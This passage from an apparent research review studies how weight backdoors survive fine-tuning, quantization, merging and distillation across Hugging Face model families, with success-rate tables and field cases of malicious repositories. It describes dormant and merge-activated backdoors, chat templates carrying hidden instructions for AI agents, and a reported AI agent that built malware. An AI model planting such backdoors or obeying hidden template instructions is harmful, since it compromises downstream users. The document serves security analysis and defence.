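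The attack in Li, Wang and colleagues' *Dormant Backdoor* was more consistent, though they tested it only on CLIP. On all five datasets, it worked on fewer than 1% of triggered images before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. The fine-tuned models were about as accurate as clean ones. On one dataset they tried five ways of fine-tuning, and the success rate ranged from 94% to 99.5%, with 96.5% for full fine-tuning.

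The reach formula assumes that the parent has a working backdoor. These parents' backdoors have a success rate close to zero, so retention has no useful value for them. The parents still carry the backdoor in their weights, so the formula can still be used if it counts models that carry the backdoor instead of models that misbehave. A full description of each derivation would need both the chance that the child still carries the backdoor and the chance that the backdoor has become active.

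Download counts suggest that an ordinary backdoor in a root base model would mostly harm people who use the root directly. A backdoor that is dormant in the root would harm only users of derived models, and testing the root for the bad behaviour would not reveal it.

### Quantizing

A quantized model is useful only if it behaves much like the original, so a backdoor that works reliably will probably survive quantization. None of the studies discussed in this section measures how often this happens, which is a serious gap because quantization is so common. In the June 2025 census of Hugging Face, about 100,000 derived models, or nearly a fifth, are not fine-tuned models, adapters or merges, and most of these should be quantized copies.

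Quantizing can also activate a backdoor. Gloaguen and colleagues cite attacks from 2024 and 2025 in which a model behaves normally until someone quantizes it. The later attack targets the GGUF format. They also suggest that users could quantize a suspect model as an easy way to bring out a backdoor like theirs without fine-tuning. If this works, a quantized copy of a parent with a dormant backdoor might misbehave even though whoever quantized it did no training.

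### Merging

Before 2025, researchers had mainly studied whether backdoors survive merging in image classifiers, and some had proposed merging as a way to clean infected language models. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) argued that a merged language model may inherit a backdoor from a single infected parent.

In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with three larger models. (This is not the group that counted models on Hugging Face.) They used three popular methods to merge an infected model with one or two clean relatives, all fine-tuned from the same base. The trigger was meant to make the merged model answer harmful requests.

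They compared two backdoors. For the first, they adapted the attack in *Merge Hijacking* and partly hid it with extra training before the merge. The second was their own attack, which stays dormant until somebody merges the model. The table gives the percentage success rate with the trigger present, and the ranges cover the three merging methods.

| Backdoor and model | Before merging | Merged with one clean model | Merged with two clean models |
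|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted, Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 22–47 | 5–25 |
| Adapted, Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 30–47 | 1–43 |
| Adapted, Qwen 3.5 9B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 91–93 | 93–94 |
| Dormant, Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 86–88 | 88–89 |
| Dormant, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0 | 95–96 | 93–95 |
| None (clean control, all models) | 0–10 | 0–7 | 0–6 |

The adapted backdoor almost never worked in Qwen, even before merging. In Llama and Gemma, its success rate averaged 42% before merging, 35% after merging with one clean model and 16% after merging with two. We would expect this decline if clean parents dilute a backdoor. But the merging method made a large difference. With two clean models, the backdoor's success rate in Gemma was about 1% or 2% under two methods and 43% under the third.

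The dormant backdoor worked about as well when merged with two clean partners as with one, although the attacker had no access to the partners and did not know which merging method the developer would use. Without the trigger, some merged Llama models answered up to 18% of harmful requests, compared with about 3% for clean merges, so a careful developer might notice a general decline in safety.

In all of these merges, only one parent was infected. If the backdoor is in the shared base model, all the parents may have inherited it. The merging methods in this study compute how each parent differs from the base, combine those differences and add them to the base's weights. An infected base therefore passes its backdoor to the merged model unless the parents' own changes happen to cancel it. The backdoor should survive more often than with one infected parent, but Chen and colleagues did not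 test this case, which matters most for a backdoor in a root.

Developers also merge adapters. Li, Liu and colleagues combined an infected adapter with a clean one for an unrelated task and attached the result to Qwen3 4B Instruct. The model's refusal rate on harmful test prompts fell from 98–99% to 9–10%, while its accuracy on the unrelated task fell by about one percentage point. They do not report how often the merged model refused requests without the trigger, so some of the drop in refusals could come from a general loss of safety instead of a backdoor. The same merge on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct is even less informative, because that model refused at most 2% of the prompts before the merge.

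### Distillation and the effect of clean data

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, and its maker may not declare the teacher as a parent, so a backdoor could spread this way between models with no recorded link.

In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait from outputs that seem to have nothing to do with it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users called Michael. They trained a second copy on these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German.

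Surprisingly, the backdoor transferred much more strongly when Clarke and colleagues added clean data. They mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 similar lists for other users, which the model wrote without the German instruction. The student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. With Gemma 3 4B, the rate rose from 0% to 99%. Longer training on the original lists had no such effect. Training Qwen on twenty times as many of these lists, without clean data, produced German at most 4% of the time.

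Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student can't tell whether the name Michael or the number task goes with German, because the two always appear together in the original lists, and that training favours the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only good explanation. The clean data therefore has to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the student went back to never answering in German.

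The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to use obsolete nineteenth-century bird names whenever the user was Michael. Adding examples in which other users got modern bird names raised the share of Michael's questions answered in a nineteenth-century style from 8% to 72%, even when they had nothing to do with birds.

None of these figures is a value of s, because the teacher had no backdoor and the mixture of data created one. Clarke and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Dubiński and others, in which backdoors did pass from teacher to student, but give no rate. Their own results are a reason not to assume that clean data always weakens a backdoor, but they mixed the poisoned and clean data in a single round of training. In a model family, one developer would train on the poisoned data and another would later train the resulting model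 on the clean data, so it would be useful to test that sequence.

Earlier work found that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Models that share a base can therefore affect one another through their outputs as well as their weights.

Distillation from a clean teacher doesn't necessarily remove an existing backdoor. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained a FAB-infected Llama 3.2 1B to imitate a clean copy, the brand name appeared in 7–17% of its answers, depending on the dataset. After ordinary fine-tuning on the corresponding datasets, it appeared in 13–44%.

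### Do results from one model apply to others?

Several of the attacks that Li, Liu and colleagues reran did not work as published. One was a backdoor that supposedly spreads between languages, so that poisoning English training data also affects a model's answers in French or Chinese. Its inventors had reported success rates above 90% in BLOOM 7B and GPT-4o, but Li, Liu and colleagues got 0% in all 24 of their cross-language tests on smaller models. Another attack, on models that carry out tasks on a computer, worked 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 1B and never in Qwen3 4B, although the share of poisoned examples was the same.

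These experiments test how easily a backdoor can be planted, which must happen before a derived model can inherit it. Larger models may be easier to infect. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on slightly poisoned data. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though the Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend. The paper also cites work from 2024 in which hidden behaviour was harder to remove from larger models. If that difficulty is common in larger models, experiments on small models underestimate s for large ones.

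This may not matter much for the biggest families on Hugging Face. The language models among the roots of the ten largest families all have 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is within the range that researchers have tested. A bigger omission is that none of the experiments above used an image generator, although one, FLUX.1-dev, is the root of the second-largest family.

### Does s multiply across generations?

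According to the reach formula, a backdoor that survives one adaptation with probability s survives two with probability s². Checking this requires fine-tuning a model twice and testing it after each round. Of the studies in this section, only the one by Cui and colleagues does this, and they say that researchers have rarely examined repeated fine-tuning. Their study stops after two rounds, whereas IBM's Granite family has five generations.

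In their second round, Cui and colleagues trained the models on code, mathematics, and some of the clean examples from the first round. The table gives attack success rates as percentages and omits BadEdit because its results are hard to interpret.

| Backdoor | Model | At release | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 70 | below 30 |
| BadNet | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46 | 0 | 0 |
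| BadNet | Llama 3.2 1B | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| BadNet, optimized for release | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| BadNet, optimized for release | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| BadNet, optimized for release | Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| P-Trojan | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| P-Trojan | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| P-Trojan | Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Multiplication predicts the middle three rows badly. Squaring the first-round results gives 83%, 0.2% and 59% for the second round, but the actual figures were 15%, 17% and 29%. This isn't a strict test, because the two rounds used different training data and each step could have its own s. But the rise from 4% to 17% would be impossible with any fixed s of 1 or less. The rise might be partly chance, since the percentages are all whole numbers, which suggests only about 100 test prompts. It might also mean that the first round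 suppressed the backdoor without removing it, in which case a child that tests clean can still pass the backdoor to its own children.

The study also gives some indication of whether backdoors that survive one round are more likely to survive the next. If surviving means keeping at least half of the original success rate, six of the nine backdoors survived the first round, including three ordinary ones. Only three survived both rounds, all of them P-Trojan, so the two rounds together filtered out all the ordinary backdoors. A backdoor found several generations down is therefore more likely to be of a persistent kind, and so more likely to survive the next adaptation. For such a mixture, using the average s in the reach formula gives too low an answer, so ordinary and persistent backdoors need separate calculations.

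P-Trojan's near-perfect results in the second round depended on repeating clean examples from the first. Without them, its success rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%. That could be the more realistic figure for Hugging Face, where the child and grandchild often have different developers and the second may not have the earlier data. When Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the two rounds, P-Trojan's success rate was 99% after the first and 98% after the second.

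Other experiments suggest that backdoors fade with more training even within one generation, but at very different speeds. When Gloaguen and colleagues extended fine-tuning from 2,000 to 10,000 steps, FAB's success rate fell from 44% to 31% on medical data and from 26% to 8% on mathematics. In *Dormant Backdoor*, increasing training from 20 passes through the data to 50 made almost no difference. The CLIP results show that similar tasks tend to preserve similar backdoors, so a backdoor may survive in a line of models built for related purposes but not in a more varied line.

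For now, giving each operation and each type of backdoor its own range makes more sense than looking for a single s. The ranges in the table below are rough because they come from a few models, not a random sample of real derived models. Most of them show retention, but those for dormant backdoors show the child's own success rate, because the parent's is close to zero.

| Operation | Type of backdoor | Plausible range of s | Evidence and gaps |
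|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one round | Ordinary | 0–0.9 | Six tests on three small language models, averaging about 0.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, one round | Built to persist | 0.1–1 | P-Trojan stayed at 1; an older attack gave mixed results under realignment |
| Full fine-tuning, one round | Activated by fine-tuning | 0–0.97 | Depends strongly on the attack, the data and the training settings |
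| Training an adapter | Ordinary | 0.05–1 | RoBERTa and CLIP only; no recent language models |
| Training an adapter | Activated by fine-tuning | 0–1 | Close to 1 in CLIP, below 0.1 in Llama 3.2 1B |
| Two rounds of fine-tuning, combined | Ordinary | 0–0.3 | One study |
| Two rounds of fine-tuning, combined | Built to persist | 0.67–1 | The same study |
| Three or more rounds | Any | Unknown | Gap |
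| Quantizing | Ordinary | Probably near 1 | Gap: no measured rate |
| Merging with one clean model | Ordinary | 0.4–1 | Two language models, with a partly hidden backdoor |
| Merging with two clean models | Ordinary | 0–1 | The same two models; depends on the merging method |
| Merging with one or two clean models | Activated by merging | 0.86–0.96 | Three language models |
| Merging models that all carry the backdoor | Any | Probably higher than with clean partners | Gap, and the most relevant case for an infected root |
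| Distilling an infected teacher into a new student | Any | Unknown | Gap: transfer is possible, but no measured rate |

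## Field data: what flagged models on Hugging Face passed on

In the experiments, researchers planted the backdoors and adapted the models themselves. Nobody can responsibly release a backdoored base model to see how far the backdoor spreads, so field evidence has to come from flaws that public models already have. The largest such study is about unsafe files, which scanners can find. It doesn't cover backdoors in the weights, which those scanners don't check for.

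### The children of 16,977 flagged models

The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face and publishes a database of the ones it considers unsafe. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 models. Nguyen and colleagues looked for them in code on GitHub, software packages, models made from them, and Spaces, which are web applications hosted by Hugging Face.

Very few of the flagged models had descendants. Only 136 of them (0.8%) had a declared child, and these 136 had 419 children in all, 43 of which also had a flag. Spread over all the flagged models, that is

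419 / 16,977 ≈ 0.025 children per flagged model

43 / 16,977 ≈ 0.0025 flagged children per flagged model

A disease with a reproduction number of 0.0025 would cause one new case for every 400 existing ones.

Still, 43 out of 419 is about 10%, compared with only about 0.8% of all models on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the total that month, used to calculate the 0.8%, as around 2.1 million. A child of a flagged model was therefore roughly 13 times as likely to have a flag as a random model. Inheritance could explain this, but so could a shared cause. People who adapt a model often use the same software as its original developers and save the result in the same file format, and the scanner often flags models because of their format.

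The parents of flagged models suggest that inheritance is rare. Of the flagged models, 3,765 declare a parent, but only 57 of these have a parent with a flag of its own. In the other 98%, the problem probably first appeared in the derived model, for instance because somebody fine-tuned a clean model and saved it as a pickle file. (Some of the parents may have had problems that the scanner missed.)

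The figures of 57 and 43 should be equal, since both seem to count flagged models that have a flagged parent. The paper's summary table could also mean that there are 57 flagged parents. They could have only 43 flagged children if some of those children are merged models, which have more than one parent. Or the 57 may include every kind of derived model and the 43 only fine-tuned ones. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Using 57 instead of 43 has little effect on the result, raising the number of flagged children per flagged model only from 0.0025 to 0.0034.

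### Why the average doesn't apply to a popular base model

The figure of 0.0025 infected children is a poor estimate for a poisoned base model, mainly because most flagged models are obscure. In the June 2025 census, Hugging Face had about 0.3 derived models per model, twelve times the figure for flagged models. Four of the 16,977 flagged models account for almost half of the 419 children. The object-detection model YOLO11 has 100, and the other three have 50, 32 and 24. An attacker who could choose would pick a model like YOLO11, or a much bigger hub. A backdoor in Qwen1.5-0.5B that survived only one adaptation in ten would still reach about 3,250 of the 32,497 models made directly from it.

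The count of flagged children is also too low, because the scanner hadn't checked many of them. For example, most of the 24 children of distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier, had no scan results. Of these 24, 83% kept the parent's risky file format, while counting flags across the whole study gives an inheritance rate of 10%. Neither figure is a value of s, because neither measures whether a backdoor in the weights survives.

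Missing family links matter less. Chen and colleagues found that uploaders declare only 68.5% of the links between popular text-generation models. If the same rate applies to flagged models, the true number of children per flagged model would be about 0.036 instead of 0.025. Obscure models may well have less complete records, but the records would have to be extremely incomplete to close a twelvefold gap.

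Finally, a flag means that a file is risky, not that somebody has tampered with it. The flagged model most common in GitHub code is a tiny test model from Hugging Face itself, which developers mainly use in automated software tests. Nguyen and colleagues examined how developers load 289 of the flagged models. Of these, 237 had flags for code that could run during loading, 59 had flags for operations that could run during use, and a few had both. None had a flag for an architectural backdoor. The scanner doesn't check for poisoned training data, so even a perfect record of its flags would not show whether the weights contain planted behaviour.

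### Users who never make a derived model

Distilbert-student's family tree also leaves out much of the model's reach. Besides its 24 children, the model had over 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks, which uses the model in its Hugging Face plugin. Activepieces is also available as container images, ready-to-run packages that people can install without seeing the model's name.

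The same is true of the flagged models as a group. Nguyen and colleagues found references to them in 5,040 GitHub repositories and 1,239 Spaces, or about twelve repositories and three Spaces for every derived model. A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and many of these repositories are probably abandoned or experimental. But developers who load flagged models seem to take few precautions. In the code they analysed in detail, Nguyen and colleagues found 553 places that load a flagged model in a way that would let its flaw take effect. They found no code that checked where a model came from or whether its file had changed.

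The reach formula leaves out all of these users, although for a model like distilbert-student they could easily matter more than the children.

An attacker may not need to alter a model. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on the software that downloads and loads YOLO models. The attackers altered two of its files so that it ran a cryptocurrency miner before loading the model. Anyone who used the altered version was exposed, whichever YOLO model they chose, and a family tree of models would not show the attack.

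### How other risks pass from parent to child

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring inheritance in the field. They took 105 real links between popular parent and child models, tested both models in each pair, and compared the results. Their tests covered three common weaknesses:

- Hallucination: how often a model adds unsupported claims when it works from a news article (10,000 articles).
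- Jailbreaking: how often it goes along with a harmful request (520 test cases).
- Prompt injection: how often it obeys instructions that someone has slipped into the text it is working on (4,900 test cases).

Of the 105 links, 75 were some form of fine-tuning. The table below shows the median difference between the child's rate and its parent's, in percentage points, with the range in brackets. The range seems to leave out some outliers.

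| Type of fine-tuning | Links | Hallucination | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19 | −6 (−21 to +7) | −3 (−15 to +36) | +22 (+16 to +36) |
| Adapters and similar methods | 16 | 0 (−1 to 0) | −4 (−9 to +1) | 0 (−8 to +3) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0 | −2 | +11 |

With full fine-tuning, prompt injection got worse throughout the range, hallucination mostly decreased, and jailbreaking rose in some models and fell in others. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that full fine-tuning amplifies risks therefore holds consistently only for prompt injection. Models with adapters stayed close to their parents on all three tests.

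Quantizing also changed little, as long as it wasn't extreme. Chen and colleagues compared four models with their most downloaded 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit copies. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly had similar rates to the originals. This helps fill a gap left by the backdoor experiments, although four models is a small sample. At 2 bits, hallucination generally increased, while jailbreaking and prompt injection often fell sharply, especially in two small models called Sailor. (The paper's introduction says that jailbreaking tends to rise at 2 bits, which doesn't match its own results.) The rates may have fallen because a small model at 2 bits is too damaged to follow any instruction properly, including a malicious one. A backdoor might stop working for the same reason.

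The remaining 18 links belonged to eight merged models. A merged model usually ended up close to either its safest or its riskiest parent, and rarely near the average of its parents. In two of the merges, for example, the hallucination rate was close to the better parent's, and in another it was almost the same as the worse parent's. If backdoors behave the same way, a merge with one infected parent would tend to keep the backdoor nearly intact or lose it almost completely. A survival probability would then describe merging fairly well, but gradual dilution would not.

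It is uncertain whether backdoors behave this way. Almost any further training can shift a model's tendency to hallucinate, because that tendency affects its ordinary answers. Ordinary training data may never contain a backdoor's trigger, so the same training may leave the backdoor intact. But a backdoor can also change more than these three risks do. Adapters barely changed the risks, while in the experiments on CLIP, training an adapter sometimes weakened a backdoor considerably.

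### Malicious models that people have actually found

Attackers upload malicious models to Hugging Face, but in the known cases the harm has been in code, chat templates or hidden files. In an early survey, *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) monitored more than 705,000 models for over three months and found 91 malicious ones. Some gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and others stole passwords from the browser. Their tool scans only for malicious code, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights.

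Many recent attacks rely on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets Python files that come with a model run on the user's computer. Legitimate models often need it, and Siddiq and colleagues found around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hosting platforms, so a request to switch it on doesn't look suspicious. In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that these repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from a single repository that contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but didn't analyze what the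 Python code would do.

A similar case in November involved a fake Llama model that stole login details. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built the model and, while testing it, infected its own machine and published its passwords. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and the researchers who discovered them found no other victims.

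Other attackers copy a well-known name. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a new OpenAI model, copied its full description, and got onto Hugging Face's trending list before the platform disabled it. The repository installed a program that steals information from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* describes how the malware excluded itself from Microsoft's antivirus scans and then disguised itself as a scheduled update for the Edge browser.

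The cases closest to a backdoor came to light in late November. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models in the GGUF format, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Three of them had altered chat templates much like those Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory. These templates contained a hidden instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the trigger phrase as "What is", which is so common that it would have triggered the instruction constantly.

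The other two models had a remote-control program for Windows attached to the end of the file, after the weights, in a part the loading software does not read. At first nothing in the model referred to it. On 26 November the attacker changed the chat templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which unpacked the program. People who had downloaded the file earlier had the program but not the template that would activate it.

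In all five models, a user could remove the problem without changing the weights. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available on another platform, Ollama, where it had 173 downloads.

These attackers from 2026 each uploaded something new that looked like a version of a popular model, and relied on people to download it directly. They benefited from the fame of hubs such as Qwen and Llama, but none of them took over a popular base model and waited for its descendants to spread the infection. The most downloaded fake had no weights, so nobody could have made a derived model from it.

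### No confirmed backdoor in a popular model's weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor in the weights of a widely used public model. The known examples are demonstrations, such as AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, in which a researcher planted the same backdoor in five major open models with one small round of fine-tuning for each. Some of the triggers were concepts that the model had to recognise from many small cues, so an inspector would have no fixed phrase to search for.

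The lack of confirmed cases is reasonable evidence against crude backdoors, because people would quickly notice if a model with millions of users misbehaved whenever someone typed "What is". But it is very weak evidence against backdoors with rare triggers, because hardly anyone has been in a position to find one. The large scans described above examined code, templates and file structure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented its findings in February as groundwork for a practical scanner of weights, which suggests that routine checks of weights did not yet exist.

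Suppose someone tested the 100 most popular base models with a method that catches half of all backdoors, and found nothing. If a share p of such models had a backdoor, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − p/2)^100, which is 5% when p is about 6%. The test would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 6% of popular base models have a backdoor. If the method caught only one backdoor in a hundred, finding nothing would hardly narrow the plausible range for p, because even if all 100 models had a backdoor, it would have a 37% chance of missing them all.

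Attackers may also have had little reason to put backdoors in the weights. A hidden miner starts earning money as soon as someone loads the model, and Pluto Security estimated that the fake Qwen2 models had brought in about $5,000. A backdoor in the weights helps the attacker only if someone deploys the model somewhere useful to the attacker and the trigger then appears there. That would suit a patient attacker with a particular target, who would also have the strongest reasons to keep the backdoor secret.

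## Simulations and platform records: recovery and reinfection

If someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, its owner can replace the file with a clean one or delete it. Either step stops people from making new infected models from that file. In a disease model, this would count as recovery. But the models people have already made from it are separate files with separate owners, and most of them will stay infected.

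### How often owners delete or change models

Owners rarely delete base models. Chen and colleagues took 17 weekly snapshots of Hugging Face between March and July 2025. In an average week, 27,311 models appeared and 6,190 disappeared, but only 127 of the deleted models had derived models. In June, 49,648 models on Hugging Face had derived models, so about 0.26% of them disappeared each week. At that rate, a base model would stay online for more than seven years on average, while interest in a new model typically lasts about six weeks.

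Popular models were deleted even less often. The 127 base models deleted in an average week had 299 direct derived models, or just over two each, while the average base model had about 11. A derived model therefore had about a 3% chance per year of losing its parent. The root models of the ten largest families in March were all still online in late June.

These snapshots miss any model that appeared and disappeared within the same week, as some malicious repositories do. They also don't record why a model disappeared, and most deletions are probably unrelated to security.

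Corrections are harder to count. Chen and colleagues classed a model as updated if its history included a later change with a word such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix" in the title, ignoring changes to documentation. By this measure, owners updated 8% of all models over the 17 weeks, and 28% of base models (13,666 of 49,648). But the count can include changes to settings files as well as new weights, and it may miss new weights uploaded under a different title.

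Only 7% of derived models had an update in the same four months, so updates could have replaced infected copies with clean ones for at most 7% of the models.

The makers of derived models might not hear about a correction. Hugging Face has a field where owners can announce a newer version of a model, but only 1,899 repositories, or 0.1%, used it. Deleting an infected base model can also make its descendants harder to find. According to Chen and colleagues, deleting base models left 528 descendants untraceable in an average week.

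### Copies stay infected, but adapters may not

To remove the backdoor from a fine-tuned, quantized or merged model, its owner would have to clean it directly or rebuild it from the corrected parent. Rebuilding a quantized copy might take minutes, but rebuilding a fine-tuned model requires the original training data and another round of training.

Adapters load their base by reference, so those that don't specify a version will switch to the corrected base at the next fresh download. An adapter tied to the old version will keep loading the infected weights as long as those weights remain available. Deleting the base would end the infection in both kinds of adapter, but might also stop them from working.

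The same mechanism would deliver a malicious replacement. The Qwen1.5-0.5B family had almost stopped growing by the time of these snapshots, so an attacker who tampered with the base then could infect only one or two new copies a week. But any of its thousands of existing adapters that doesn't specify a fixed version of the base could load the tampered file, regardless of the adapter's age.

There seem to be no public cases of a correction or a malicious replacement reaching adapters in this way, and no one has measured a replacement's survival rate. The adapter experiments used adapters trained on a base that already had the backdoor, whereas here the adapter would be trained on a clean base and later run on an infected one.

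The assumption that backdoored models recover fails for copied weights unless each owner acts separately. It holds for many adapters, but they all recover together, at a time the base model's owner decides.

### How time to discovery limits the damage

For copied weights, the time it takes to find a backdoor determines how many direct derived models inherit it. If a base model gains c such models a week and the backdoor survives in each with probability s, about scT of them inherit it in T weeks.

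The number gained each week usually falls as interest fades. Suppose a base model with a backdoor will eventually have 1,000 direct derived models, all of them copies, and interest in it declines exponentially with an average of six weeks. The expected number of infected children after T weeks is then

1,000 × s × (1 − e^(−T/6))

With s = 0.5, this gives:

| Weeks until discovery | Infected direct children |
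|---|---|
| 2 | 142 |
| 6 | 316 |
| 12 | 432 |
| 26 | 493 |

Finding the backdoor after two weeks instead of twelve prevents 290 infections. Finding it after twelve weeks instead of twenty-six prevents only 61, because most people who wanted to adapt the model have already done so by then.

Late discovery of a backdoor prevents more infections if the base model is still popular. The family of FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, grew by about 630 models a week over the same 16 weeks. At s = 0.5, each week of delay would add about 315 infected models. However, most people customize image generators with adapters, so correcting the base could clean many of the infected models.

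After the owner withdraws the base, people can still adapt its infected children. At the branching ratio of 0.21 estimated for fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the 316 children infected in six weeks would produce only about 37 infected descendants in later generations. The number would be much larger in a deeper family.

Nobody knows how long a backdoor in a popular model would stay hidden, because there are no confirmed cases to measure. One with a rare trigger could easily stay hidden until after people have stopped copying the model.

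Recovery plays a larger role in networks where a repaired machine stops infecting others and the links form loops. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) models a company's computer systems, which staff can patch where they are. An outbreak dies out if

κρ(M) < δ

where κ is the overall strength of spread, ρ(M) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, and δ is the rate at which staff contain compromised systems. This is a version of the eigenvalue rule, so faster containment raises the threshold. In a family tree of models, ρ(M) is zero, and the condition holds however slowly people respond. Responding faster reduces the number of infected models but doesn't move the family across a threshold.

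### Can generated text close the loop?

Text can travel from a derived model back to its base, even though weights can't. People publish text that models write, and developers collect it, deliberately or not, to train other models. This could give a root base model the incoming links it lacks in its family tree. A root trained on text from hundreds of other models, with thousands of derived models of its own, would be much more like the hubs in the classic epidemic result.

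Even this doesn't create a loop between model files, because a file published this year can't have been trained on text written next year. A loop appears only if we treat successive versions of a model as one node. This makes sense when a company regularly retrains a model and releases it under the same name.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, built an epidemic model with such a loop. It concerns *model collapse*, the loss of quality and variety in models that train on other models' output, and not backdoors. The two populations are collections of data (D) and AI models (M), and each member is susceptible, infected or recovered. A data collection becomes infected when it takes in too much machine-written text, and a model becomes infected when it trains on an infected collection. In outline, the numbers of infected collections and models change as follows:

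dI_D/dt = β_D(I_M/N_M)S_D − (γ_D + μ_D)I_D

dI_M/dt = β_M(I_D/N_D)S_M − (γ_M + μ_M)I_M

S is the number susceptible, I the number infected and N the total. The two β terms are infection rates. γ_D is the rate at which people filter machine-written text out of the data, γ_M is the rate at which they retrain models on clean data, and the μ terms are the rates at which old collections and models go out of use. Wang recommends the SIRS version, in which immunity is temporary.

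Both versions have the same basic reproduction number:

R₀ = √(β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)])

The formula for R₀ has a square root because an infection must pass through both populations to return to the one where it started. In Wang's baseline scenario, if the two populations are the same size, an infected model infects 0.216/0.09 = 2.4 data collections, and each of those infects 0.34/0.119 ≈ 2.9 models. One infected model therefore leads to about 6.9 others after a full round, and the square root of 6.9 is 2.62. If either β is zero, R₀ is zero because the infection can't return, which is also why the family tree has zero eigenvalues.

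Wang also gives an optimistic scenario with R₀ = 1.10 and a pessimistic one with 6.63. All three values are above the threshold, but Wang calls the calibration illustrative, and it is very rough. Wang derives β_D from six estimates of how much web text AI wrote between 2023 and 2025, the last of which is a projection. Wang gets γ_D by multiplying the accuracy of AI-text detectors by a guess at how many platforms use them.

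These estimates have a more basic problem as measures of contagion. The equations assume that only infected models contaminate data, but a model trained entirely on human writing also produces machine-written text. The growth of such text on the web therefore mostly reflects how many people use AI, and would happen even if no model ever trained on another's output. A backdoor would fit the equations better in this respect, since a clean model has no backdoor to pass on, but nobody has measured backdoor infection rates across the web.

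Wang's model also has no hubs. Wang compared its equations with a simulation of 100 data collections and 50 models, each linked to most members of the other population. The equations fit the simulation closely, with an R² of about 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. When a fifth of the simulated models produced ten times as much text as the others, R² fell to 0.29, so the equations are least reliable in the uneven networks where hubs might matter most.

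Wang's experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, suggest that human text slows model collapse considerably. Each round trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 partly or wholly on text from the previous round's model. After seven rounds on machine-written text alone, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts human text, rose from 34 to 127. When half of the text in each round was human, perplexity rose only to 36.

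### Do backdoors survive in generated data?

If nobody includes the trigger when collecting a model's answers, those answers will contain almost nothing from which another model could learn the backdoor.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They planted five types of backdoor and then asked the models ordinary questions. Most of the backdoors worked at least 85% of the time when the trigger was present, but at most 0.45% of the answers to ordinary questions contained the attacker's material. They conclude that training on such answers is quite resistant to ordinary backdoors.

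They also designed an attack meant to spread through generated text. It makes a model include the attacker's material in answers to unrelated questions, and in most of the backdoor tests it raised the share of affected answers above half. But the backdoor is then no longer well hidden, since anyone who reads a few dozen of the model's answers might notice something odd.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Developers can train a student model on the tokens the teacher picked or on the probabilities, which contain far more information.

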